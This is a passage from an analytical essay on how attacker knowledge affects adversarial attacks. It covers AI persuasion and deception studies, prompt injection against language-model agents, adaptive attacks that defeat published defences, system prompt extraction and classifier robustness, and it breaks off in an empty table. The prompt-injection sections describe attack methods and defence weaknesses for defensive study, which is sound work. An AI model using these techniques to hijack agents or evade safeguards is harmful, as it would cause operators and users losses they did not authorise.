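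*Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) predicts that other methods will find benefits from personalisation, and some researchers have found them. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports that ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological traits, including personality, influenced their attitudes and intended behaviour in marketing, politics and health. Traits may be more useful than demographic facts because they are more directly related to how someone responds to an appeal.

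A much-cited result in favour of personalisation has recently become weaker. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and politics. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81%, compared with a human who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could have been due to chance. The facts gave human opponents no detectable advantage.

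Testing whether personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original paper reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but in a correction of September 2026, Salvi and colleagues traced this figure to a calculation error. Personal information raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a 95% interval from a 3% fall to a 128% rise, so the experiment is compatible with a large benefit or none.

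In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, a sample large enough to measure small effects. In some conversations the model received the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it, and some versions also used demographic and political facts in training. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (interval 0.22 to 0.64). Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, about five times as much.

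Even the generic models got some information about their targets during a conversation, because people reveal something of what they think when they talk, and a model can answer their objections as they come up. A conversation moved opinion 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from this information, but a conversation also lasts longer and contains more arguments, and the experiment did not separate these effects.

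*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a persuader can achieve without prior information about the individual. The study compared how well AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and human persuaders changed opinions on ten political issues. The models beat debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions by 4.6 points, although the debaters had picked the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

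The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Even after studying what the model would have said in their place, the debaters trailed by 4.1 points. This gap disappeared when the experimenters limited the models to human speed and length. The models' advantage was also similar in most of the groups examined, including those based on age and politics. If people respond this similarly, personalising the arguments would add little.

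When the team questioned participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### When persuasion is deceptive

These experiments measure movement towards an opinion. Their success rates aren't rates of deception, because someone who changes her mind about sanctions after hearing accurate facts has not been deceived. The results do suggest that deceiving people would not be much harder than persuading them. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, even though the most persuasive prompt asked for facts and evidence.

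Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones, but this is a correlation across conversations that mixed the two, and the experimenters did not assign anyone to hear only falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which chatbots persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories, and other work in which they persuaded people to adopt them.

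The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that used invented statistics in personalised debates and shifted opinions more than ordinary human arguments did. The persuader, the honesty of the arguments and the personalisation all differed at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

### Finding out what the target believes

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) tests whether a persuader can discover what it needs to know about a target. In its task, MindGames, the persuader has to lead a simulated target to a particular choice by deciding which information to reveal. The right information depends on what the target already knows and wants, which the persuader can ask about. When persuaders had to find this out for themselves, people did about 11 percentage points better than o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024.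 When persuaders received the target's knowledge and preferences at the start, o1-preview did better than people. The model could use these facts to plan, but it often failed to ask for them.

Unlike real people, the target in MindGames reasons strictly from the information it receives. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) used a similar task with both simulated and real targets. Language models again did badly against the simulated target when they had to discover its beliefs, but they were better than human persuaders at influencing real people. General skill at arguing can apparently make up for a poor understanding of the individual.

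Fraud gives a different result. Phishing emails pose as legitimate messages to get the reader to click a harmful link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent test emails to 101 volunteers. About 12% clicked the link in a generic email, compared with 54% for emails that a language model had personalised using public information and 54% for emails by human experts. Each group had only about 25 people, and the tailored emails differed from the generic ones in more than the personal facts, so the gap does not cleanly measure the effect of those facts.

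Knowing the individual target could still plausibly matter more in email fraud than in politics. A good argument about sanctions can work on nearly anyone, but a fraudulent email has to look like something its particular reader would expect to receive. Those expectations, which the previous section called priors, differ a great deal from one person to the next.

### The deception before Normandy

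Military deceivers have long tried to fit their lies to what the enemy already thinks. In 1944, German commanders widely expected the main Allied invasion of France at the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The Allies planned to land in Normandy, so they reinforced the Germans' expectation by simulating a large army group in south-east England, nominally under General Patton, with dummy landing craft and false radio traffic. German agents in Britain who were secretly working for the British sent matching reports.

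The Allies could also check whether the Germans believed the story. They were reading many enciphered German messages and the reports that Japan's ambassador in Berlin sent to Tokyo. Shortly before the invasion, the ambassador reported a conversation in which Hitler said he expected diversionary landings elsewhere, followed by the main attack across the Strait of Dover. These intercepts gave the Allies something like query access, because they could send a false report and sometimes see how the Germans interpreted it. However, the intercepts came late, and the Allies could not choose what they covered.

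After the landings on 6 June, the story changed to fit what the Germans could now see. The new version was that Normandy was a diversion meant to draw troops away from the Pas-de-Calais. On 9 June the double agent Juan Pujol, whom the British called Garbo, sent his German controllers a message saying so. Substantial German forces stayed near Calais for weeks.

The records show that false reports reached German headquarters, that officers repeated them in their assessments, and that the mistaken belief lasted, but not what the Germans would have done without the deception. The commanders had expected an attack at Calais before most of the false reports arrived, and keeping troops there was a reasonable precaution for anyone unsure of the Allies' plans. Allied bombing of bridges and railways would also have slowed any move to Normandy. The commanders' existing belief made the deception easy,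 but it also makes the effect hard to measure, because an attacker who tells a target what it already thinks will look successful even if the target ignores the false information.

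## Language-model agents that read untrusted content

If a language-model agent, rather than a person, opens a fraudulent email, the attacker has to fool the model, which may be able to act on the message at once.

Suppose the car park company gives an agent access to its complaints inbox and lets it look up charges and issue refunds. The manager asks it to summarize the day's complaints and refund anyone the barrier charged twice. The driver, who paid only once, sends a complaint containing text meant to make the agent refund her anyway.

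### One stream for commands and data

Ordinary software can keep commands apart from data. A database, for example, can accept a command with blanks and receive their contents separately, so nothing a customer types as her name can become a command. A language model instead receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the text of every email or web page it opens as one long sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. This training makes the model likely to respect that ranking but doesn't guarantee it, and the same network interprets both the markers and the attacker's text.

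The model therefore has to infer who is speaking and what the user wants, and it can get either wrong. It may mistake the driver's text for an order from the manager, or it may correctly attribute the text to the driver but wrongly infer that the manager would want the agent to follow it. Mistakes about what the user wants are hard to train away, because people often do want an agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote, such as the steps in a manual or a colleague's list of corrections. An agent that ignored every instruction in the text it reads would resist prompt injection but couldn't do these tasks.

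A successful attack also requires the model to act on its mistake, and the web agents that reported text revealed by resizing seldom did.

### What the attacker may know

The driver's chances depend on what she knows about the model, the system prompt, the manager's request, the tools and the defence.

If the target company uses a commercial model, an attacker can pay for access to the same model and practise on it. She won't have its parameters, but she avoids most of the problems of practising on a surrogate. The system prompt is usually private, though models sometimes reveal it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) note that someone extracted the whole system prompt of Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. They also report finding commercial agents that disclose which tools they can use.

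The manager's request matters because the model is more likely to accept text that seems to belong to the task. The driver can guess that an agent reading complaints has something to do with refunds, but she may not know that it refunds only double charges. If she knows which tools the agent has, she can aim for something it is able to do, since an agent without access to the payment system can't refund her even if her text deceives it.

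The attacker also benefits from practising on her own account because she sees every answer there. When she attacks the company's agent, she may see only whether the money arrives.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The defences add instructions to the prompt, retrain the model on known attacks, use a separate detector, or rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically in tests that used old attacks or general-purpose automated ones.

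Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defence. They used automated methods that repeatedly propose a text, score the result and improve it, and held a contest for human attackers. Against most of the defences, these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two prompt-based defences had let through as few as 1% of static attacks but let through more than 95% of adaptive ones. For a model retrained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Defences for image classifiers had repeatedly failed in the same way.

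Nasr and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the defences. They kept each defence's original test where they could, so the difficulty of the tasks and the definition of success may vary between defences.

The figures also don't measure the value of knowledge alone, because the adaptive attackers had more feedback and computing power too. One of the automated methods made 160 attempts on each target, in 32 sessions of five, and learned from the results. Another method, used against the detectors, received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and the driver would not get such a score from the company's inbox.

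One comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the attacker's knowledge. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent attempts the same tool call both times, the user's request probably didn't cause it, so MELON flags it as the result of planted text. In tests on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, an automated search with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search full information about the defence, it succeeded 95% of the time. That information cut the failure rate from 24% to 5%, but the attack usually worked without it. Other defences might depend more on secrecy.

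In the contest, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and every challenge was beaten by at least one of them. On a selection of these challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the humans because a challenge counted as beaten if anyone beat it, so a single contestant might have done worse than the search.

### Learning from the defence's reactions

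*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers who differed in what they knew about the defence. The researchers copied pages from ten websites and added pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices but had harmful links behind their buttons. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed something into a fake sign-in page or granted a permission.

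The attacks were tested on two kinds of agent, both using Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One received only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the buttons and other elements on the page. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 92% of the time against the screenshot-only agent and 89% of the time against the other.

The unaware attacker knew the website and the user's task but not the defence, and used the same pop-ups throughout. The adaptive attacker had a description of how the defence worked and got up to ten rounds of feedback on each page. Zhang and colleagues then tested the chosen page in three new runs, so the adaptive rates don't just reflect one lucky attempt out of ten.

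The table shows the three defences that made a clear difference to at least one agent. SnapGuard looks for signs of an attack in the screenshot, DeAction checks whether each action fits the user's task, and In-Context Defense shows the agent examples of how to handle suspicious content.

| Defence | Agent | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
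| SnapGuard | Screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | Screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshots and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshots and page elements | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Average of all 10 defences | Screenshots only | 78.2% | 91.9% |
| Average of all 11 defences | Screenshots and page elements | 81.4% | 92.0% |

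The averages rose by only 11 to 14 percentage points because most of the defences barely hindered the unaware attacker, which left little room for improvement. The gains were largest against SnapGuard. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, which is a poor indicator of whether the page is malicious. An attacker can gain a great deal by learning that a defence relies on such an incidental feature.

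The results also depended on the choice of static attack. When Zhang and colleagues tried pop-ups from an older benchmark that openly state their harmful purpose, several defences cut the success rate to nearly zero. Some of the same defences did almost nothing against the new pop-ups, even though those didn't target any particular defence. A low success rate for static attacks may therefore mean only that the testers chose obvious ones.

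Zhang and colleagues then took pages refined against the Qwen agents and tried them on agents built with two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, behind the same defences. The attacker in this test knew the defence but had never queried the new agent.

| Model behind the agent | Screenshots only | Screenshots and page elements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (original target) | 98.3% | 96.6% |
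| Gemma-4-12B | 92.2% | 84.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 83.9% | 94.7% |

The attack's success rate was 2 to 14 points lower when the attacker had practised on a different model from the target. Image attacks often lose much more when the surrogate and the target have different architectures. The pop-ups probably transfer better because they use ordinary language and familiar page designs, which all the models can interpret, whereas small pixel changes depend on details of a particular network. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the pop-ups transfer, because Zhang and colleagues reused only selected pages, which had worked almost every time on the original agents.

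### How success grows with repeated attempts

The models in these web tests were small, and the best commercial models resist prompt injection much better. In the CAISI tests described earlier, repeating an attack raised its success rate considerably. Some developers now publish success rates after different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared the documents of four developers and found that only Anthropic showed how success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks.

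The Claude Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from a passage quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows what the single-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

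| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Same test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface without added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
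| Opus 5, later Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 2.0% within 15 | Not known |

As in the CAISI tests, repeated attempts help the attacker a great deal, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. The tests differ, so a reader can compare Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol but not with Opus 4.5.

The attacker's knowledge determines which column matters. An outsider who can send only one message, with no chance to practise, succeeds at roughly the single-attempt rate. If the driver can reproduce the company's agent on her own account, she can test emails there unobserved and send only one that works. Her chance of success with a single email may then be closer to the rate for many attempts. The better she knows the system prompt, the tools and the likely request, the closer her copy will be to the real agent.

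Attack success also depends heavily on the agent's working environment. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On the graphical interface, added safeguards lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if these scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

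More recent models continue the trend. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. But the card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow at least some malicious instructions. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness was in using graphical interfaces.

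Schneier concludes that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts, but still advises against using agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage. Six thousand failures in a random sample of all possible attacks would imply a success rate below about 0.05%, but these attempts included only what those particular people tried, and a more skilled attacker might find something they missed.

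### Checking the output

An operator can also restrict the agent's actions with ordinary program code, so that a deceived model causes less harm. Deep and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets, such as an access token, and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and used the replies to improve its next messages.

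Deep and colleagues compared nine configurations. One had no defence and failed almost immediately. Five had a single defence that either screened incoming messages or relied on the model to follow security instructions. After 25 rounds these five had leaked only part of the protected text, but each eventually leaked nearly all of it, the weakest after 39 rounds and the strongest after 277.

Two configurations included an output filter, a program that blocks any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. They leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, by Deep and colleagues' count. (Their description of six runs with 5,000 attacks each would make 30,000.)

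This success is less impressive than it sounds because the filter and the program that scored the leaks both looked for exact pieces of text. A reply that paraphrased or encoded a secret could have passed the filter and been counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems.

The ninth configuration combined all the defences except the output filter. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst leak scored 0.10, and revealing a single secret would have scored 0.30. By this measure, it also kept all three secrets, although Deep and colleagues report only one run of it.

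The task was narrow in other ways. The attacker typed directly to the model instead of planting text in something it would read, and the model could only reply. The operator also knew in advance which strings had to stay secret. The car park company can't list in advance which refunds to block, because a refund to the driver looks much like one to someone who deserves it.

### Limiting what planted text can cause

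In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2025) reviewed 85 papers on agent security. They attribute much of the danger to weak isolation, which lets a problem in what the agent reads spread to its plans and actions. About two-thirds of the papers concern attacks on what the agent reads, and fewer than 5% concern weaknesses in how it acts.

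The simplest way to isolate an agent is to remove its tools. If the agent that reads complaints can't issue refunds, the driver can at most make it write a misleading summary. The drawback is that an employee has to handle every refund.

A more flexible design fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Defeating prompt injections by design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes one such system. The design could work as follows for the car park.

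1. A planning model sees the manager's request but no complaints. It writes a short program that gets a plate number and date from each complaint, looks up the charges and refunds any duplicate to the card that paid.
2. A second model reads the complaints. It has no tools, and it can return only a plate number and a date.
3. Ordinary code runs the program, rejects anything that isn't a valid plate number or date, and issues the refunds.

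Even if the driver completely deceives the second model, she can influence only two values. If she makes it return a false date, the code looks up that date and finds no duplicate charge. She can't change the order of the steps, the condition for a refund or the card that receives the money. Like protecting enough meters on a power grid, this design does not rely on secrecy, because an attacker who has read the whole program still can't change it.

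The operator gives up flexibility in return. Suppose a customer writes that he overstayed because of a medical emergency and attaches a letter from the hospital. An agent that could change its plan after reading the letter might handle this sensibly, but the fixed program has no step for it. The design also can't carry out a request such as "do whatever the maintenance company asks for in its email", because the plan would depend on what the email says.

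The operator can recover some flexibility by recording where each piece of information came from. The code might let the agent copy an address from a complaint into its summary but refuse to send customer records to that address. But someone has to write these rules, and the rules will sometimes block what the user wants, for example when a customer asks the company to send her receipt to a new address.

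In such cases the agent can ask a person for approval. This takes time, and someone who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them carefully. Another model can replace the person, but it makes errors too. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DeAction raised false alarms on harmless pages in 43 of 60 runs for the agent that received page elements and in 5 of 60 for the agent that received screenshots.

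An agent that follows a fixed plan can still collect false information. The company can catch a false claim of double charging by checking its own records. But if it also refunds customers who say the barrier was broken, and keeps no record of faults, the driver can get her money back with an ordinary lie.

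## Defence by robustness, secrecy and randomness

The fixed plan for the car park's agent and the protected meters on a power grid make an attacker's knowledge of the target useless. An operator can also try to keep that knowledge secret, as the grid operator does by changing the admittance of lines without revealing the changes. Nobody has a complete defence of either kind for image classifiers, and training a classifier to withstand an attacker who knows everything about it usually makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures.

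### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered each picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here y is the correct label of picture x, and E is the average over the training pictures. The attacker solves the maximum inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimum outside them. Developers approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). They attack a batch of pictures using the classifier's current gradient, adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and repeat with the next batch. This trains the classifier against an attacker with full knowledge.

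Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered plates. Suppose the car park's program can tell an 8 from a B by the faint texture of the paint or by the shape of the strokes. The texture gives the right answer 99% of the time, but a change within the budget can always reverse it. The shape gives the right answer only 90% of the time, but no change within the budget affects it. Ordinary training leads the program to use the texture, which gives 1% errors instead of 10%. Under attack, the texture gives 100% errors and the shape still gives 10%, so adversarial training leads the program to use the shape. The program then misreads ten times as many unaltered plates as it would after ordinary training.

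In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list the accuracy of published classifiers with and without an attack by someone who has full knowledge of the classifier. The next table shows CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8/255. The second and third rows come from an older edition of the list, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
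|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best in the newer list, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 classifier is almost as accurate on unaltered pictures as the ordinary one, but it is also much larger. An attacker with full knowledge can still fool it on about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise label correctly. Another entry, which mixes the answers of an accurate network and a robust one, labels 95.19% of unaltered pictures correctly and 69.71% under attack.

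Adversarial training prepares a classifier for one kind of change, but the classifier may do worse on others. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, three adversarially trained classifiers recognized between 22% and 39% of pictures with heavy simulated fog, while an ordinary classifier recognized 74%. Adversarial training did help on average across many kinds of damage to the picture.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker

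The figures above come from the best attacks anyone has tried, and a better attack could lower them. Certified robustness, by contrast, is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated budget alters the output. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, is one way to get it.

The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and p_B is the probability for the runner-up, no change to the picture shorter than

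R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ(s) is the probability that a normal variable falls below s standard deviations from its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With colour values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula follows from how the noisy copies overlap. An attacker who changes the picture by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If she moves it a short way compared with σ, most of the new cloud lies where the old one did, so the votes can't change much. In the worst case for the operator, a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the copies with label A from the rest. A change of length r then lowers A's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers A from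 90% to 61% and raises the runner-up from 10% to 39%, and a change of length 0.64 makes the two equal.

This argument does not depend on what the attacker knows about the classifier, σ or the method. In practice the operator has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The attacker must also be unable to predict the particular noise the operator will draw.

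The guaranteed radius is usually small. If the attacker spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly over a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, each colour value moves by less than half a step on a scale from 0 to 255. The budget of 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet allows changes almost ten times as long. Adding more noise doesn't necessarily help, because the classifier has to recognize the picture through the noise. If doubling σ to 1 lowered p_A to 0.7 and raised p_B to 0.3, the radius would shrink to 0.52.

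The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside the budget. In an image-scaling attack, for example, the small picture that reaches the classifier may differ completely from the one it would have received without the attack. Nor does the guarantee ensure that the label is correct. A program that read every character as an 8 would have an unlimited radius, and if noise makes the car park's program misread an honest customer's plate, the guarantee applies to the incorrect reading.

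### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case against it

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that only the key of a military cipher should need to be secret. A design is a poor secret because many people have to know it, an enemy needs to learn it only once, and replacing it is expensive. A key is easier to protect and change. A modern 128-bit key also has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for an attacker to try.

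Few secrets in machine learning work as well as cryptographic keys. A secret JPEG quality setting between 50 and 100 has only 51 possible values, and an attacker can often identify it with about 70 queries. A classifier's parameters have vastly more possible values, but they are not a good key either. Knowing a cipher's old key doesn't help an attacker guess the new one, but a classifier retrained on the same data will share many of the old one's mistakes, so an attack on one may work on the other.

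The best argument against applying the principle strictly is that most attackers don't have full knowledge, and defending against those who do reduces accuracy every day. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers assume attackers have powers they rarely would, and then accept large losses of accuracy to resist them. *PubDef* proposes that the operator instead take every ordinary precaution, such as keeping the parameters secret, hiding scores and monitoring queries, and train the classifier against the attacks that remain.

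Secrecy that eventually fails can also be useful, because it delays the attacker. Suppose the car park replaces its reading program every 60 days, and a driver needs 40 days to work out how to fool each version. She can cheat for 20 days out of 60. If she had the program's parameters and needed only one day, she could cheat for 59. Secrecy therefore prevents about two-thirds of the fraud, as long as each new program defeats the old attack.

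Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, accept that an operator may keep some things secret, but think a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. Wagner also worked on PubDef, which assumes an attacker who cannot run a query attack. The disagreement is partly about whether operators can stop query attacks, and the evidence on stateful detectors suggests that they often can't.

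### A defence against attackers with public models

PubDef assumes that the attacker downloads a public model, uses it to build a deceptive picture and sends the picture to the target. It also assumes that she can't train her own model. For each set of images, Sitawarin and colleagues combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, which gives 264 possible attacks.

They first treated the contest as a game. In a small version, the attacker chooses one of four public models to attack with PGD, and the operator has four classifiers, each trained to resist attacks from one of those models. When the operator picks a classifier at random with the best possible probabilities, 73% of attacked pictures are labelled correctly. A single classifier trained against all four attacks did much better, labelling between 90.4% and 96.3% correctly against each attack.

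The full defence is also a single classifier. Its training set mixes unaltered pictures with PGD attacks built on three or four public models that were trained in different ways, for example one with ordinary training and another with adversarial training. The attacks don't depend on the classifier being trained, so the developers can compute them once in advance. The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures and under the most effective of the 264 attacks. For each set of images, all three classifiers have the same architecture.

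| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef also resisted attacks it had not trained on. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 1.7 points lower under the worst of all 264 attacks than under the attacks it trained on, and on ImageNet it was 7.6 points lower. Attacks built on several public models did no better than those built on the best single one.

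But against an attacker with full knowledge, PubDef's accuracy fell to 0%. An operator choosing between the two defences therefore needs to estimate what share of attacks will come from attackers with full knowledge. Croce and colleagues list the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at 58% accuracy under a full-knowledge attack. If the two sets of tests are comparable, PubDef stops more attacks overall when that share is below about a quarter.

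The choice of defence also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 pictures are attacks, all by people with full knowledge of the target. Compared with PubDef, the adversarially trained classifier would resist 58 more attacks but mislabel about 1,070 more ordinary pictures. It would be the better choice only if a deception did at least 18 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The case for PubDef has weakened since 2023, at least for CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained classifier from 2024 would resist 74 attacks and mislabel only about 240 more ordinary pictures than PubDef, although it needs a larger network.

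PubDef is also weak against attacks that query the model. Sitawarin and colleagues tested the three CIFAR-10 classifiers against the Square Attack, with and without a defence that adds slight random noise to each query.

| Training | Noise | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | No | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | No | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
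| Ordinary | Yes | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial | Yes | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | Yes | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

With noise, PubDef is the most robust of the three, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures falls by seven points, which shrinks its lead over adversarial training from 11 points to 4. An attacker who knew about the noise could repeat each query and average the scores. Averaging ten scores cuts the noise to about a third but takes ten times as many queries.

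The assumption that the attacker can't train a model is also weak. In the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier, 1,180 images were enough to train a useful surrogate. Someone who has read about PubDef could even follow its training method with the same public models, then attack her own copy. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker with enough money could train a private surrogate, but they did not test how well attacks made with one would work.

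### Hiding whether a defence exists

An operator might not disclose that a target is defended, and an attacker who doesn't know this may choose the wrong kind of surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to calculate how much difference this ignorance makes. The table shows the error rates that one attack, VNI-FGSM, caused on ImageNet.

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
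| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the operator announces that the target is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and causes an error rate of 36.41%. If the operator keeps the choice secret, the operator does best by using an undefended target 21.53% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker picks, so secrecy lowers it by 0.34 percentage points.

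Secrecy helped the operator in 11 of 18 cases, which covered nine attacks on two sets of images, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the most effective attack, secrecy gave the operator no benefit on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, which is true in these games, but the effect is tiny. A sensible operator nearly always uses a defended model, so an attacker can assume that there is a defence. To gain even this small benefit, the operator would have to run an undefended model some of the time, which would be disastrous if an attacker learned its parameters.

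### Tuning a classifier for one attacker

A defence designed for attackers who lack one kind of knowledge can help attackers who lack another. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) studied settings that every developer has to choose anyway, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training. A low learning rate tends to produce a less smooth classifier, meaning that its gradient changes more quickly from one point to the next.

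A rougher classifier may have larger gradients, which helps an attacker who uses a surrogate, but its gradients are less similar to those of a typical smooth surrogate, which hinders her. In these experiments, the second effect was stronger. An attacker who uses queries doesn't need the gradients to be similar, and a rough classifier usually has a misclassified picture closer to the original for her to find.

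Zimmer and Karame tested both attackers on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One built her attack on ten surrogate models, and the other used the Square Attack with 500 queries. The table shows the accuracy of a single network.

| Training | No attack | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
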